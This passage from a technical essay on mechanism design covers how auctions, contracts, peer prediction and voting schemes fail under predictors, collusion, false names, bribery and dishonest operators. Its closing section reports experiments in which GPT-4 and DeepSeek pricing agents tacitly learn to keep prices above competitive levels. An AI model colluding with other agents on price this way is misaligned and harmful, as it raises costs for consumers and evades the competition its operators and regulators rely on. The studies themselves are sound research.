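The seller loses as much as Ines does. The total falls because in a quarter of the auctions Ruth gets the space although Ines values it more. Ines can't do better by changing her bid. She now wins only when her bid exceeds Ruth's value, so a bid of $b$ earns her $b(v-b)$ on average, and the best choice is still $v/2$.

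Sealed envelopes don't protect Ines if Ruth works out her bid from her past behaviour. But this would show in the auction records, because Ruth's winning bids would repeatedly be just above Ines's losing ones.

In the second-price auction, foreseeing an honest bid earns Ruth nothing, though she can still use it to hurt Ines.

### Payments that depend on exact beliefs

In the first-price example, the prior mattered only for working out a bid. Mechanisms that build the prior into their payments are much more fragile.

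Brooks and Du (2025) describe how the problem came to light in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*. In the late 1970s, Roger Myerson was using a computer to study revenue-maximising auctions. In two of his first three runs, the bidders' values were correlated, and the seller earned as much as if she had known them. The values were independent in the third run, and Myerson built his theory on that case. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean (1985, 1988) later showed how general the result for correlated values was.

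Suppose two bidders each value an item at 6 or 9 with equal probability, and their values match with probability two thirds. In a second-price auction, a bidder with value 6 gains nothing. A bidder with value 9 gains 3 if her rival's value is 6, which has probability one third, so her expected surplus is 1. The seller can take this surplus by requiring everyone who enters to accept a side bet: the bidder receives 1 if her rival reports 6 and pays 2 if her rival reports 9. A bidder with value 6 expects to break even on the bet, since $\tfrac23\cdot1-\tfrac13\cdot2=0$. A bidder with value 9 expects to lose $\tfrac23\cdot2-\tfrac13\cdot1=1$, exactly her surplus. Neither can change the result of her bet by lying, because it depends only on her rival's report. The seller's expected revenue rises from 7 to 8, which is the item's full expected value to the winner.

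The seller can extract the bidders' whole surplus whenever different values go with sufficiently different beliefs about the rivals. But a bidder with value 6 who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that her rival's value is also 6 expects to lose 0.2, so she stays out. A bidder who can predict her rival's value enters only when it is 6, collects 1 each time, and averages 1 per auction. That is twice what she would average in the plain second-price auction, although the seller meant to leave her with no surplus.

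Brooks and Du think that a larger mechanism that first asked people what they believe and then chose the bets would only move the difficulty, because the messages would have to be as rich as the theory's own descriptions of information, and nobody could expect real people to play such a game as intended. They also doubt that anyone consciously holds beliefs in the form the theory uses. An auditor can at least spot the dependence on shared beliefs in the payment formula. If a participant's payment varies with the others' reports in a way that has nothing to do with what she receives, someone has probably written a prior into the formula.

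### Contracts that depend on common knowledge

Participants may know far more about one another than bidders in an auction do and still be unable to prove what they know to a court. John Moore and Rafael Repullo (1988) designed mechanisms for this situation. These mechanisms work in stages and rely on each person foreseeing how the other will act later.

Ines orders a desk from Tom. Both will see whether it turns out to be worth 10 or 14 to her, but a court could not tell, and they want the price to equal the value so that Tom has a reason to build it well. They agree on the following stages:

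1. Ines states the value. If she says 14, she pays 14 and takes the desk.
2. If she says 10, Tom may accept, and she pays 10.
3. If Tom challenges her instead, she pays a fine of 9 and may buy the desk for 13. If she buys, Tom receives the 13 and the fine. If she declines, Tom is left with an unsold desk and pays a fine of 9 as well.

Suppose the desk is worth 14 and Ines says 10. If Tom challenged her, she would buy at 13, since that is less than the desk is worth, and Tom would collect 22. He therefore challenges, and the lie costs her 8 overall. If the desk is worth 10, she would decline to pay 13 and a challenge would cost Tom 9, so he accepts her word. Because both foresee this, Ines tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

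This reasoning fails if there is even a tiny chance that one of them misjudges the desk. Suppose Tom has seen a good desk and Ines says 10. If he trusts her to be honest, he must conclude that she saw a poor one. She would then refuse to pay 13, because even if his challenge made her doubt what she saw, she would value the desk at about 12. So Tom does not challenge. But if he never challenges, Ines should say 10 even when she has seen a good desk, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

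Philippe Aghion, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues published this argument in 2012, along with a more general result. A goal is Maskin monotonic if an acceptable outcome stays acceptable when it has only risen in people's preferences. If a goal lacks this property, any staged mechanism that achieves it under common knowledge also has a bad equilibrium under some arbitrarily small disturbance of that knowledge.

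In 2018, Aghion, Ernst Fehr and colleagues published a laboratory test of a Moore-Repullo mechanism. Buyers lied about the value in a substantial number of cases, even when both sides knew it perfectly. Many expected to gain by lying because they did not trust their partner to respond rationally. A little uncertainty about the value made lying more frequent and more persistent.

A strategically superior participant would understand the stages perfectly, but the mechanism works only if she also believes that the other side understands them and has no way of changing what the other side expects. Suppose Ines sends a program to negotiate, and the program is publicly committed to declining every offer after a challenge. Tom then has no reason to challenge, and Ines gets a desk worth 14 for 10. The contract also doesn't protect an honest buyer, because if Tom challenges out of confusion or malice,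 Ines loses 9 despite telling the truth.

### Paying people to agree

Even when everyone is rational and has the right beliefs, a mechanism may have several equilibria. This problem is severe in peer prediction, a family of schemes for buying honest information that the buyer cannot check, such as labels for images. The buyer asks several people the same question and pays each person according to how their answer compares with the others'.

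In the simplest scheme, Tom and Ruth each say whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and each earns 1 if they agree. Cats and dogs are equally common, and each labeller independently sees the right animal 80 per cent of the time. If both are honest, they agree with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. Honesty is an equilibrium because, whatever Tom saw, Ruth probably saw the same animal. But always writing "cat" without looking is also an equilibrium, and it pays both of them more because they agree every time.

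In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a correction that subtracts the rate at which a labeller's answers agree with the other's answers to different pictures. Honest labellers then earn 0.68 minus 0.5, or 0.18, while those who always write "cat" earn nothing. However, if both labellers swap "cat" and "dog", they still earn 0.18. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that no peer-prediction scheme can rule out such relabelling without prior knowledge. It also shows that relabelled reports are as useful for decisions as honest ones if the buyer knows how the labels were changed. To work that out, she needs some outside information, such as a few pictures whose contents she knows.

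A good predictor does more damage than a relabeller. If Tom can predict what Ruth will write, including her mistakes, he can write the same thing without looking at the picture. He earns 1 under the simple scheme and 0.5 under the corrected one, and his labels give the buyer no information beyond Ruth's. The buyer sees only that the two labellers agree unusually often, which could also be a sign of skill. Checking some answers against known truth would distinguish copying from skill, but people use peer prediction because such checks are expensive.

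Most peer-prediction schemes also assume that the buyer knows how people's observations are related. Han and colleagues' mechanism instead estimates the relation from the reports and pays enough to keep honesty attractive despite errors in the estimate, with a margin that shrinks as the data accumulate. Compared with a buyer who knew everything from the start, the extra cost over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the extra cost per round approaches zero. They prove that no such mechanism can do better in the worst case. But the mechanism still guarantees only that honesty is a labeller's best choice if everyone else is honest. The model also assumes that labellers care only about the current round, so the proof does not cover a labeller who misreports early on to shift the estimates that will set her later pay.

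In some mechanisms, a small change removes the bad equilibria. A second-price auction has a bad equilibrium in which Ruth bids enormously high and everyone else gives up. Brooks and Du point out that a secret, slightly random minimum price would make honest bidding strictly best, at negligible cost to the seller, but they leave open whether real bidders would respond to such small incentives. Novikov describes a similar device in incentive schemes, where arbitrarily small bonuses steer indifferent subordinates to the intended solution.

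### Exploiting an opponent who learns

The guarantees so far have required somebody to know the equilibrium. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews the reasons to doubt that anyone does. Under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in reasonable time. Participants in repeated auctions often adjust their bids by trial and error, or use software to do it.

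The usual standard for such learning is regret. If $a_t$ is the action chosen in round $t$ and $u_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in that round, then the average regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\frac1T\Big[\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_t)\Big].$$

A learner has no regret, in the technical sense, if this quantity shrinks to zero or below no matter how the payoffs arise. She then does about as well as she would have by repeating the best single action throughout, which is a weak protection guarantee.

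*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how a seller can get around it. The buyer's value is new in every round: ¼ with probability one half, and ½ or 1 with probability one quarter each. An ordinary monopolist can do no better than a fixed price, which earns ¼ per round. The buyer uses a "mean-based" learning algorithm, meaning she nearly always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far for her current value. Many popular algorithms are mean-based.

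The seller lets her bid 0 or 1. A bid of 1 wins the item, which is free in the first half of the game and costs 1 in the second half. With value 1, the buyer always has reason to bid. With value ½, she gains ½ a round and then loses ½ a round, so her running total from bidding stays positive until the end, and she keeps buying at twice what the item is worth to her. With value ¼, her total falls to zero two thirds of the way through the game, and she stops. The seller averages ⅓ per round. By adding more options and timing the free and expensive periods carefully, he can get arbitrarily close to ½, the item's entire average value. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends full extraction to several mean-based buyers and a seller who does not know which algorithm they use.

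Braverman and colleagues argue that stopping when the price jumps is an obvious choice only for a buyer who knows the seller's plan, because a learner cannot tell whether high prices are the new norm or a passing anomaly. A rule against bidding above one's value reduces the seller's gain but does not eliminate it. In the same example, a seller who gradually lowers his minimum price still averages 7/24, between the monopolist's ¼ and the ⅓ above. Braverman and colleagues also note that search engines rarely publish how they set minimum prices, so an advertiser who is the only bidder for a keyword may be playing against a seller who adapts to her. She can watch for a run of cheap wins followed by rising prices.

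*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies the same contest in general two-player games. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the payoff a player could get by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the other player respond optimally. Under mild conditions, an optimiser facing any no-regret learner can secure about this much per round. Against a mean-based learner, the optimiser can sometimes get more, provided the learner has at least three actions.

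In their example the Stackelberg value is 0. The learner can play Left, Middle or Right. For the first half of the game, the optimiser makes Left very slightly profitable, Middle costly and Right neutral, so she plays Left. Then he changes his move, and Middle becomes the profitable choice, at 1 a round. But Middle's total payoff is still negative from the first half and only recovers as the game ends, so she plays Right, which earns her 0 and him 2 a round. He averages 1 a round over the whole game, and she has no regret, because no single action repeated throughout would have earned her meaningfully more than zero.

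She could have noticed that *whenever she played Right*, Middle would have been better. Swap regret measures exactly this:

$$\frac1T\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\pi(a_t))-u_t(a_t)\big],$$

where $\pi$ may replace each action by another. In the example it is about ½ per round. Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's swap regret vanishes, no opponent can average more than the Stackelberg value against her. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) supplies the converse: if a learner's swap regret does not vanish, there is some game in which an opponent can exploit her. A known method turns any no-regret algorithm into one without swap regret, so this protection is available to anyone who knows to ask for it.

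A learner needs a stronger guarantee when she has private information. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2024) finds that in repeated first-price auctions, an opponent can get no more than the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner whose value is fixed and public. If her value is private and changes from round to round, the opponent can sometimes get much more. Braverman and colleagues had already shown that a seller facing a single buyer can earn no more than the monopoly revenue if the buyer also has no regret about not having bid as if her value were lower. For a much wider class of games, *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) defines a version of swap regret and shows that a learner is safe if and only if it vanishes. Efficient algorithms can guarantee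 that it vanishes, but calculating it from a record of play is NP-hard. A buyer of bidding software may therefore do better to ask for a proof that the algorithm has this guarantee than to inspect its results.

These limits may only take effect after many rounds. Hartline gives a game in which the leader's Stackelberg value is 0 and the learner's better action earns her only slightly more than her worse one. If the difference is 0.01 and the leader gets 1 whenever she picks the worse action, she can pick it in a tenth of the rounds with an average regret of only 0.001, which gives him 0.1 per round. For a standard learning algorithm with two actions and payoffs of up to 1, the bound Hartline states guarantees regret that low only after about 2.8 million rounds.

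The Stackelberg value also only limits what the opponent gets, and it may leave the learner with little. For example, a buyer with perfect learning software still pays the monopoly price. The two-player results do not carry over unchanged to larger groups. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an optimiser facing two learners gets less than his Stackelberg value, so several learners are not necessarily easier to exploit than one.

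### Rules that do without shared beliefs

The obvious fix is to make the guarantee independent of participants' beliefs, usually by requiring the ex post equilibrium of Bergemann and Morris. Ex post equilibrium differs from dominant-strategy equilibrium only when a person's payoff also depends on what others know.

Suppose Ines and Ruth, who each have a private survey, bid for an oil lease. To each of them, the lease is worth her own survey figure plus half of the other's. The operator sells it to whoever reports the higher figure, for one and a half times the lower reported figure. If Ines's figure is 10 and Ruth's is 4, and both report honestly, Ines pays 6 for a lease worth 12 to her. If her own figure had been below 4, winning would still have cost her 6, and the lease would have been worth less than that to her. So if Ruth reports honestly, Ines does best by reporting honestly too, whatever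 Ruth's figure is, and she gains nothing by spying on it.

But Ruth may not be honest. If she reports 9, she still loses the auction, and Ines pays 13.50 for a lease worth 12. If honesty were a dominant strategy, the others' lies could reduce Ines's surplus but could not make lying better for her than honesty. An ex post equilibrium holds against a participant who knows everything, but it fails against one who lies for reasons outside the model or makes a mistake.

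Bergemann and Morris later studied a stronger requirement, robust implementation, under which every equilibrium must give the intended outcome whatever people believe. In work published in 2009, they found that this is possible only if people's payoffs do not depend too much on one another's information. In a symmetric case with $n$ participants, where each other person's information counts $\gamma$ times as much as one's own, $\gamma$ must be below $1/(n-1)$. The limit is 1/2 with three participants and 1/10 with eleven. Even ex post equilibrium may be too strong a requirement. Brooks and Du cite a 2006 result by Philippe Jehiel and colleagues that, when payoffs are interdependent and each person's information has several dimensions, generically the only rules with an ex post equilibrium are those that ignore private information.

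Brooks and Du therefore survey a less demanding approach, informationally robust design. It allows equilibria that depend on beliefs, but the designer evaluates a mechanism by its guarantee, which is the designer's payoff in the worst equilibrium under the worst arrangement of information. Because the worst case covers arrangements in which one participant knows far more than the rest, a high guarantee protects against superior information. The guarantee may fail if some participants play badly, since it assumes that everyone shares a common prior and plays an equilibrium.

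Brooks and Du acknowledge other weaknesses. Maximising the guarantee would select a mechanism that always gives the designer 1 over another that gives 2 in all but one far-fetched case, where it gives 0. The approach also requires that everyone have a safe option that never leaves her worse off, which can be severely limiting. Suppose a public good costs one dollar and is nearly certain to be worth the same amount to each of two people, somewhere between 50 cents and a dollar. Taking the safe option means contributing nothing, so if one person takes it, the other would have to pay the full dollar. Every mechanism with such an option then has an equilibrium in which nobody pays and the good is never built, although both people would gain from splitting the cost. Some of the recommended auctions also require carefully calibrated randomisation, which bidders may not trust the designer to carry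 out.

Feng and Liu add that when people use a mechanism built for the worst case, the resulting data may show that the worst case does not hold, which gives the designer a reason to replace the mechanism.

### The cost in trade between one buyer and one seller

How much a designer gives up by not relying on beliefs depends on the problem. In one classic case, Ruth owns a bicycle worth $c$ to her and $v$ to Ines. Each value is private and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the bicycle changed hands whenever $v$ exceeded $c$, the average gain from trade would be 1/6.

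The VCG mechanism would achieve this with dominant strategies, but Ines would pay $c$ and Ruth would receive $v$, so somebody else would have to contribute the difference, which is the whole gain from the trade. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983) proved that the problem remains even without requiring dominant strategies. If the two values are independent, with continuous distributions over overlapping ranges, no mechanism can be Bayesian incentive compatible, attract both sides voluntarily, run without a subsidy and always produce trade when trade is worthwhile.

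For these uniform values, equilibrium play can achieve at most 9/64, about 84 per cent of the full gain. A simple double auction has an equilibrium that achieves this. Ines names a bid and Ruth an asking price, and if the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two. In that equilibrium, Ines bids $\tfrac23v+\tfrac1{12}$, Ruth asks $\tfrac23c+\tfrac14$, and they trade only when $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least ¼.

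Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson (1987) showed that, under mild technical conditions, only posted prices make honesty a dominant strategy, ensure that neither side ever loses by taking part, and need no outsider to add or remove money. The price may be random but may not depend on what the traders report, and they trade if both accept it. A price of ½ produces trade a quarter of the time, with an average gain of ½ per trade, so the expected gain is 1/8, or 75 per cent of the full gain.

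By that comparison, a mechanism that doesn't depend on beliefs gives up one ninth of the gains the double auction achieves, but this assumes that both traders play their equilibrium strategies. Suppose instead that Ruth can foresee Ines's bid and asks for exactly that amount whenever it exceeds $c$. Ines bids as before, and doesn't bid when her value is below ¼, since she wouldn't trade in equilibrium. The table gives average gains in 128ths; the full gain from trade is 21⅓.

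| Rule | Ines (buyer) | Ruth (seller) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double auction, both in equilibrium | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Double auction, Ruth foresees the bid | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Posted price of ½, with or without foresight | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Foresight raises the total here because Ruth no longer loses sales by asking too much, whereas it lowered the total in the first-price auction. But the increase in trade doesn't make the market better for Ines. She prefers the double auction against an equal and the posted price against a predictor, and she may not know which she is facing.

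Traders facing a posted price don't need correct beliefs, but whoever sets the price still needs some. A price of $p$ yields an average total gain of $p(1-p)/2$, which is 0.125 at ½ but only 0.045 at 0.9. At either price, honesty is dominant and neither trader can lose by taking part, so the designer couldn't detect a bad price by checking the incentive and protection guarantees. It would show up as a market in which hardly anyone trades. For a designer who does not know the distribution of values, Brooks and Du cite a 2022 argument by Zhang that drawing the price at random gives the best worst-case result among rules of this kind.

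## When participants collude, pose as several people, or run the mechanism

The DSIC condition compares two reports by one participant while everyone else's reports stay fixed, so it covers only one person deviating at a time. Two people can sometimes both gain by changing their reports together, and one person can sometimes gain by entering twice. The condition also assumes that the operator applies the announced rule.

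### Two bidders who overbid together

In the earlier example of the two parking spaces, now with VCG payments, X's van needs both spaces, and X values the pair at 10. This time Y and Z each value one space at only 2. If all three bid honestly, X wins and pays 4, the total value Y and Z would have had without X.

Now suppose Y and Z both bid 10. Their total of 20 beats X's 10, so each gets a space. Without Y, the others could have had a reported value of at most 10. With Y, they still have 10, from Z's bid. Y pays the difference, which is zero, and so does Z. Each gains 2, the seller loses the 4 that X would have paid, and the spaces go to Y and Z, who value them at 4 in total, instead of X, who values them at 10.

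Y could not do this alone. If Y bids 10 and Z stays at 2, they still beat X, but Y pays X's bid of 10 minus Z's bid of 2, which is 8 for a space worth 2. So Y has to trust Z before bidding. Once Z bids 10, Y can do no better than bid 10 as well, so neither has a reason to break the agreement. They don't need to know X's value exactly, because the scheme works as long as each bids above it. X has no defence, since outbidding them would cost it 20.

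### One bidder under two names

A single bidder who values each space at 2 can enter as both Y and Z without having to trust a partner. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call this false-name bidding and point out that it is easier than collusion on the internet, where another email address costs almost nothing.

In one example, a bidder lowers her payment by using two names, without exaggerating her values. She values each of two goods at 7 and the pair at 14, while a rival wants only the pair, at 12. Under one name she wins both and pays 12. If she enters as two people who each bid 7 for one good, each name pays 12 minus 7, or 5, so she pays 10 in total.

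Yokoo and colleagues call an auction false-name-proof if honest bidding under a single name is a dominant strategy even for someone who has several names. They prove that no auction for bundles of goods can have this property and always allocate efficiently. The proof works with the same numbers:

1. Let Y want one good at 7, Z the other at 7, and X the pair at 12. Efficiency requires that Y and Z win. Y would also have won with a bid just above 5. A bidder who really valued the good at just above 5 could not owe more than that, or she would stay away. So Y cannot owe more than about 5 at a bid of 7 either, or Y would lower the bid. The same goes for Z.
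2. One bidder who values each good at 7 must therefore get both for about 10 at most. Otherwise she would split into Y and Z.
3. Now take a bidder who values each good at 5.50. The pair is worth 11 to her and 12 to X, so efficiency gives it to X. But if she claims to value each good at 7, she gets both for about 10 and gains about 1. Honesty is not her best strategy, which contradicts the assumption.

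VCG is false-name-proof if a newcomer never adds more to the total value when more bidders are already present. The example violates this condition. If only X is present, Z's bid of 7 for one good adds nothing to the total of 12, but if Y is present too, Z's bid raises the total from 12 to 14. The condition holds for identical goods when each bidder values each additional unit no more than the one before. It has to hold for the declared preferences as well as the true ones, because one participant's false all-or-nothing bid can make false names profitable for someone else.

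### Group strategy-proofness

Let $u_i(s_C, t_{-C})$ be the payoff of participant $i$, given her true type, when the members of a group $C$ report $s_C$ and everyone else reports the truth. A mechanism is group strategy-proof if no group has a joint report $s_C$ such that

$$u_i(s_C,t_{-C})\;\ge\;u_i(t_C,t_{-C})\quad\text{for every } i \text{ in } C,$$

with a strict gain for at least one member. A weaker version, weak group strategy-proofness, excludes only the joint lies from which every member strictly gains.

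The office thermostat's median rule satisfies the stronger version. The temperature drops below 21 only if Tom or Ruth reports less than 21, and whoever does so ends up further from their ideal. Raising it would hurt Ines or Tom in the same way. A fixed price with enough stock for everybody also satisfies the stronger version.

Most auctions don't have this property. In a second-price auction where Ines values the item at 10 and Ruth values it at 6, Ruth can bid zero, which saves Ines 6 and costs Ruth nothing. That violates the stronger version but not the weaker one, because Ruth gains nothing. If Ines later pays her 1 outside the auction, both gain, but neither version counts such payments. VCG fails even the weaker version, as Y and Z showed. It can fail even where false names are harmless. Yokoo and colleagues describe two bidders who prefer different goods. Each values her preferred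 good at 10, the other at 9 and the pair at 18. If both bid honestly, each gets her preferred good for 8. If each pretends to want only that good, both get it free.

A mechanism that resists collusion can still fail when one person uses several names. The median rule resists groups, but Ruth defeated it by voting three times. Similarly, a lottery among everyone willing to pay a fixed price gives groups no reason to lie, but a person can nearly double her chance of winning by entering twice.

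Copies of a program that all work for one owner are harder to guard against than a ring of separate bidders. They need no side payments or trust, because the owner comes out ahead whenever one copy's loss is smaller than another's gain. The definitions above consider whether each member of a group gains, but only the copies' total gain matters to their owner.

### Owners of several television stations

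In 2016 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began buying back broadcasting licences from television stations so it could sell the frequencies to wireless carriers. It bought them through a deferred-acceptance clock auction, in which the offered prices fall and each station decides when to drop out and stay on the air. Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal proved that such auctions are strategy-proof and weakly group strategy-proof. Their proof assumes single-minded bidders, which here means that each decides about one station.

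Someone who owns two stations can gain by keeping one out of the auction. Suppose the government needs two licences, and four stations are worth 2, 3, 5 and 9 to their owners. The price falls until only two stations remain, which happens at 5, so the two cheapest sell for 5 each. If one person owns both, she gains 5. But if she withholds the station worth 3, the price stops falling at 9, and she gets 9 for the station worth 2, a gain of 7. The independent owner of the station worth 5 also sells for 9, gaining 4. The government pays 18 instead of 10.

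Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, estimated each station's value from its cash flow and simulated the FCC's spectrum auction with the actual station owners. When owners of several stations withheld some of them, total payouts rose by 13.5 per cent at the amount of spectrum the auction cleared, and by 42.4 per cent at the larger amount the FCC first aimed for. Owners of single stations gained almost as much as owners of several. Withholding a few stations was enough to raise payouts, so the owners may not have needed much coordination.

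These figures are simulated and don't prove what any particular owner intended. The model also predicted substantially lower payouts than the FCC made. But the trading record fits the theory. Private equity firms sold 40 per cent of the stations they had bought before the auction in it, and another 54 per cent soon afterwards at a loss. Selling at a loss makes sense if withholding those stations had already raised auction prices. These firms held only a small fraction of the jointly owned stations. Owners could use this strategy without breaking a rule or hiding their identity.

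### A bribe that may cost nothing

An outsider can also change what participants want by promising them money. Schemes that pay people for agreeing with one another are especially vulnerable. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin 2015) describes an attack that Andrew Miller devised against SchellingCoin, a proposal for reporting facts to a blockchain. Users vote on whether something is true, and everyone who votes with the majority earns a reward $P$. Truthful voting is a Nash equilibrium, because a user who expects the others to vote truthfully earns $P$ by doing the same.

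The attacker promises to pay $P+\varepsilon$ to anyone who votes for the falsehood, but only if the truth wins. With $P=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, a voter earns the following amounts.

| | She votes for the truth | She votes for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for the truth | 1 | 1.01 |
| Most others vote for the falsehood | 0 | 1 |

Voting for the falsehood pays more in both rows. If everyone therefore votes for it, the falsehood wins, the condition for the bribe is never met, and the attacker pays nothing. Voters don't have to believe that the attack will succeed, because the attacker bears the risk that it fails.

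The attacker needs people to believe his promise to pay. Even an anonymous stranger can make a believable promise by putting the money in a blockchain program that pays it out automatically. With 101 voters, he could owe 1.01 each to at most 50 people, so he must show that he has about 50.50, even if he expects to spend none of it.

Woett, a commenter on *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* (DanielVarga, 2015), doubted that the bribed vote could be dominant, because that would seem to leave only one equilibrium. The bribed vote is only weakly dominant, and other equilibria exist. Suppose 51 people vote for the truth and 50 for the falsehood. The truth wins, and the attacker owes 50.50. If one of the 51 switches, the falsehood wins and she still gets 1, so she gains nothing by switching. Voters who could arrange exactly this split would collect the attacker's money and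 still produce the true result. Buterin considers this idea and finds it fragile, because if voters only randomise, each prefers to vote for the bribed side with a higher probability. Identical programs might manage the exact split better than strangers do.

Buterin prefers a repair from Paul Sztorc, which makes voters put down deposits and takes more from the minority the closer the vote is. The bribe then also has to cover the lost deposit. With deposits of 50, the attacker in the example would have to show that he has about 2,550 instead of 50.50. The attack still works for anyone with that much. Bitcoin-style mining has the same structure, since a miner who works on the losing version of the ledger earns nothing. Buterin concedes that it has survived anyway, perhaps because enough miners are altruistic to make an attacker doubt he would succeed. In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*,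 Buterin (2015) makes the more general point that systems which withstand collusion up to a certain size remain exploitable by anyone larger.

Spreading power among many small participants may make bribery cheaper. If an attack would cost a miner 100, but her own choice changes its chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points, a bribe of a little over 0.10 outweighs her expected loss. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) uses this effect to show that an earlier estimate of the cost of bribing a majority was too high. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) publishes working bribery contracts aimed at Ethereum's validators, who deposit ETH and vote on new blocks. Its model puts the best bribe for persuading a validator to leave at 9.23 ETH, or about 34,000 dollars. That figure assumes validators are rational, and the contracts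 show only that making a believable offer is no longer the main difficulty.

### When the seller runs the auction

In a second-price auction for a parking space, Ines bids 10 and Ruth bids 6. The seller, who alone sees the bids, tells Ines that the second-highest was 9.99. Ines cannot object, because somebody might have bid 9.99. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) calls this a safe deviation, meaning that whatever each bidder observes could also have happened if the seller had followed the rules. The paper calls an auction credible if no safe deviation is better for the seller than following the rules.

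People who run auctions have used their position to raise the price. One auctioneer in Connecticut admitted to charging a trusting customer his full bid on every lot, even where the next bid was considerably lower. Online advertising sellers have raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out invented offers, known as chandelier bids.

Akbarpour and Li then prove a trilemma for auctions that maximise the seller's revenue and charge only the winner, when bidders have independent private values drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. Such an auction can have any two of these properties, but not all three: static (everyone bids once, without seeing the others' bids), strategy-proof, and credible.

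| Auction | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, sealed | yes | no | yes |
| Second-price, sealed | yes | yes | no |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

The conflict arises because honesty is a dominant strategy only if what Ines pays depends on other people's bids and not on hers. A seller who knows all the bids before naming the price can then misreport the other bids to her. In a first-price auction, Ines knows she will pay her own bid if she wins, so the seller can't change her price by misreporting other people's bids.

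An ascending auction avoids the conflict by hiding the top bidder's value from the seller. Suppose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and bidding starts at the revenue-maximising minimum of ½. Ruth drops out at 0.6, leaving only Ines. The seller could invent a rival and push the price to 0.7, but Ines's value is equally likely to be anything from 0.6 to 1, so the chance that she stays is only ¾. The seller would then expect 0.7 × ¾ = 0.525, less than the 0.6 Ines would pay now.

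That calculation assumes that the seller can't predict Ines. If a program has learned from Ines's past behaviour that she will stay until 0.9, the seller can invent bids up to 0.89 at no risk. The ascending auction is still strategy-proof, but it is no longer credible, because its credibility was a guarantee about the operator's incentives that depended on the operator not knowing when Ines would drop out. The same calculation applies to a seller who plants bids through an accomplice on somebody else's platform, and predicting well improves her odds in the same way.

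*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even the optimal first-price auction is not credible when the seller has private information about her own costs. In the paper's example, two bidders each value the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. A seller with no costs should announce a minimum price of 1, and one with a cost of 0.7 should announce 2. The seller with no costs gets a bid of 5/3 from the first bidder, then tells the other bidder that her minimum is 2. Half the time he pays 2, and otherwise she accepts the 5/3 bid, so her average revenue is 11/6. Bidders who expect this will bid less from the start, which leaves the seller worse off than if she could commit to the rules. The ascending auction stays credible here, and publicly announcing the minimum price makes the first-price auction credible again.

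### Prices that rise without an agreement

Competition between sellers is also a mechanism, and its outcome guarantee is that prices stay low. The guarantee weakens when the same sellers meet repeatedly. Suppose two sellers earn 10 each per round at a high price and 4 each at the competitive one. A seller who undercuts earns 15 for one round, after which both charge the competitive price for good. If each counts the next round's profit $\delta$ times as much as the current one's, the high price holds when

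$$\frac{10}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;15+\frac{4\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is, when }\delta\ge\tfrac{5}{11}.$$

Pricing programs can learn to collude without communicating. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies programs competing in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action brings in each situation. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one program cut its price, a period of low prices followed as punishment, and then prices gradually returned to the high level.

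Language models can reach prices above the competitive level without long training on the pricing task. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The researchers tested two versions of the instructions. Both asked for the highest long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions, and were much higher under the one that did not mention undercutting. To test whether the agents' written reasoning affected prices, the researchers reset finished runs, replaced the notes with worries about a price war, and ran the next step again, which led to higher prices.

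The size of the effect depends on the model. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with the cheaper DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Under the instructions that had produced the higher prices, the final price was above the competitive price in 76 per cent of runs, but above the monopoly price in only about 5 per cent. Under the other instructions, the average price was below the competitive price.

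In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether such collusion survives differences between the sellers. They used DeepSeek-R1 models as the agents and set the agents' patience through their instructions.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models with unequal access to price data | 7% |
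| One patient model and one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

The pair of unequal size is the most relevant to a market with a superior participant. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed, so the gap in ability slowed the collusion but did not prevent it. It would be unsafe to rely on a superior seller to undercut the rest.

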